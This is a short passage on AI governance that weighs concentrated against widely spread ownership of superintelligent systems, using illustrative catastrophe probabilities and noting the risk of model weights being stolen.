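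Some people conclude that power over AI should be spread as widely as possible. That works if defence is fairly easy, since each new owner can protect itself and no one can dominate the rest, but it could be disastrous if attack is easy. If every owner of a superintelligence had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance each year of using it to cause a catastrophe that nobody could stop, the chance of a catastrophe in a given year would be about 0.5% with five owners and 63% with 1,000.

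Suppose that a single owner has a 1% chance each year of imposing a permanent tyranny, and that this would be as bad as the catastrophe. A single owner would then be more dangerous than the five owners but far safer than the 1,000. All these numbers are invented, and the five might also fight one another. But when attack is easy, the calculation gives some support to having a handful of owners who can inspect one another's systems, with courts and legislatures able to check each of them.

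That arrangement would be hard to maintain because every owner would have to protect its weights from theft, and a single leak could increase the number of owners from five to thousands.
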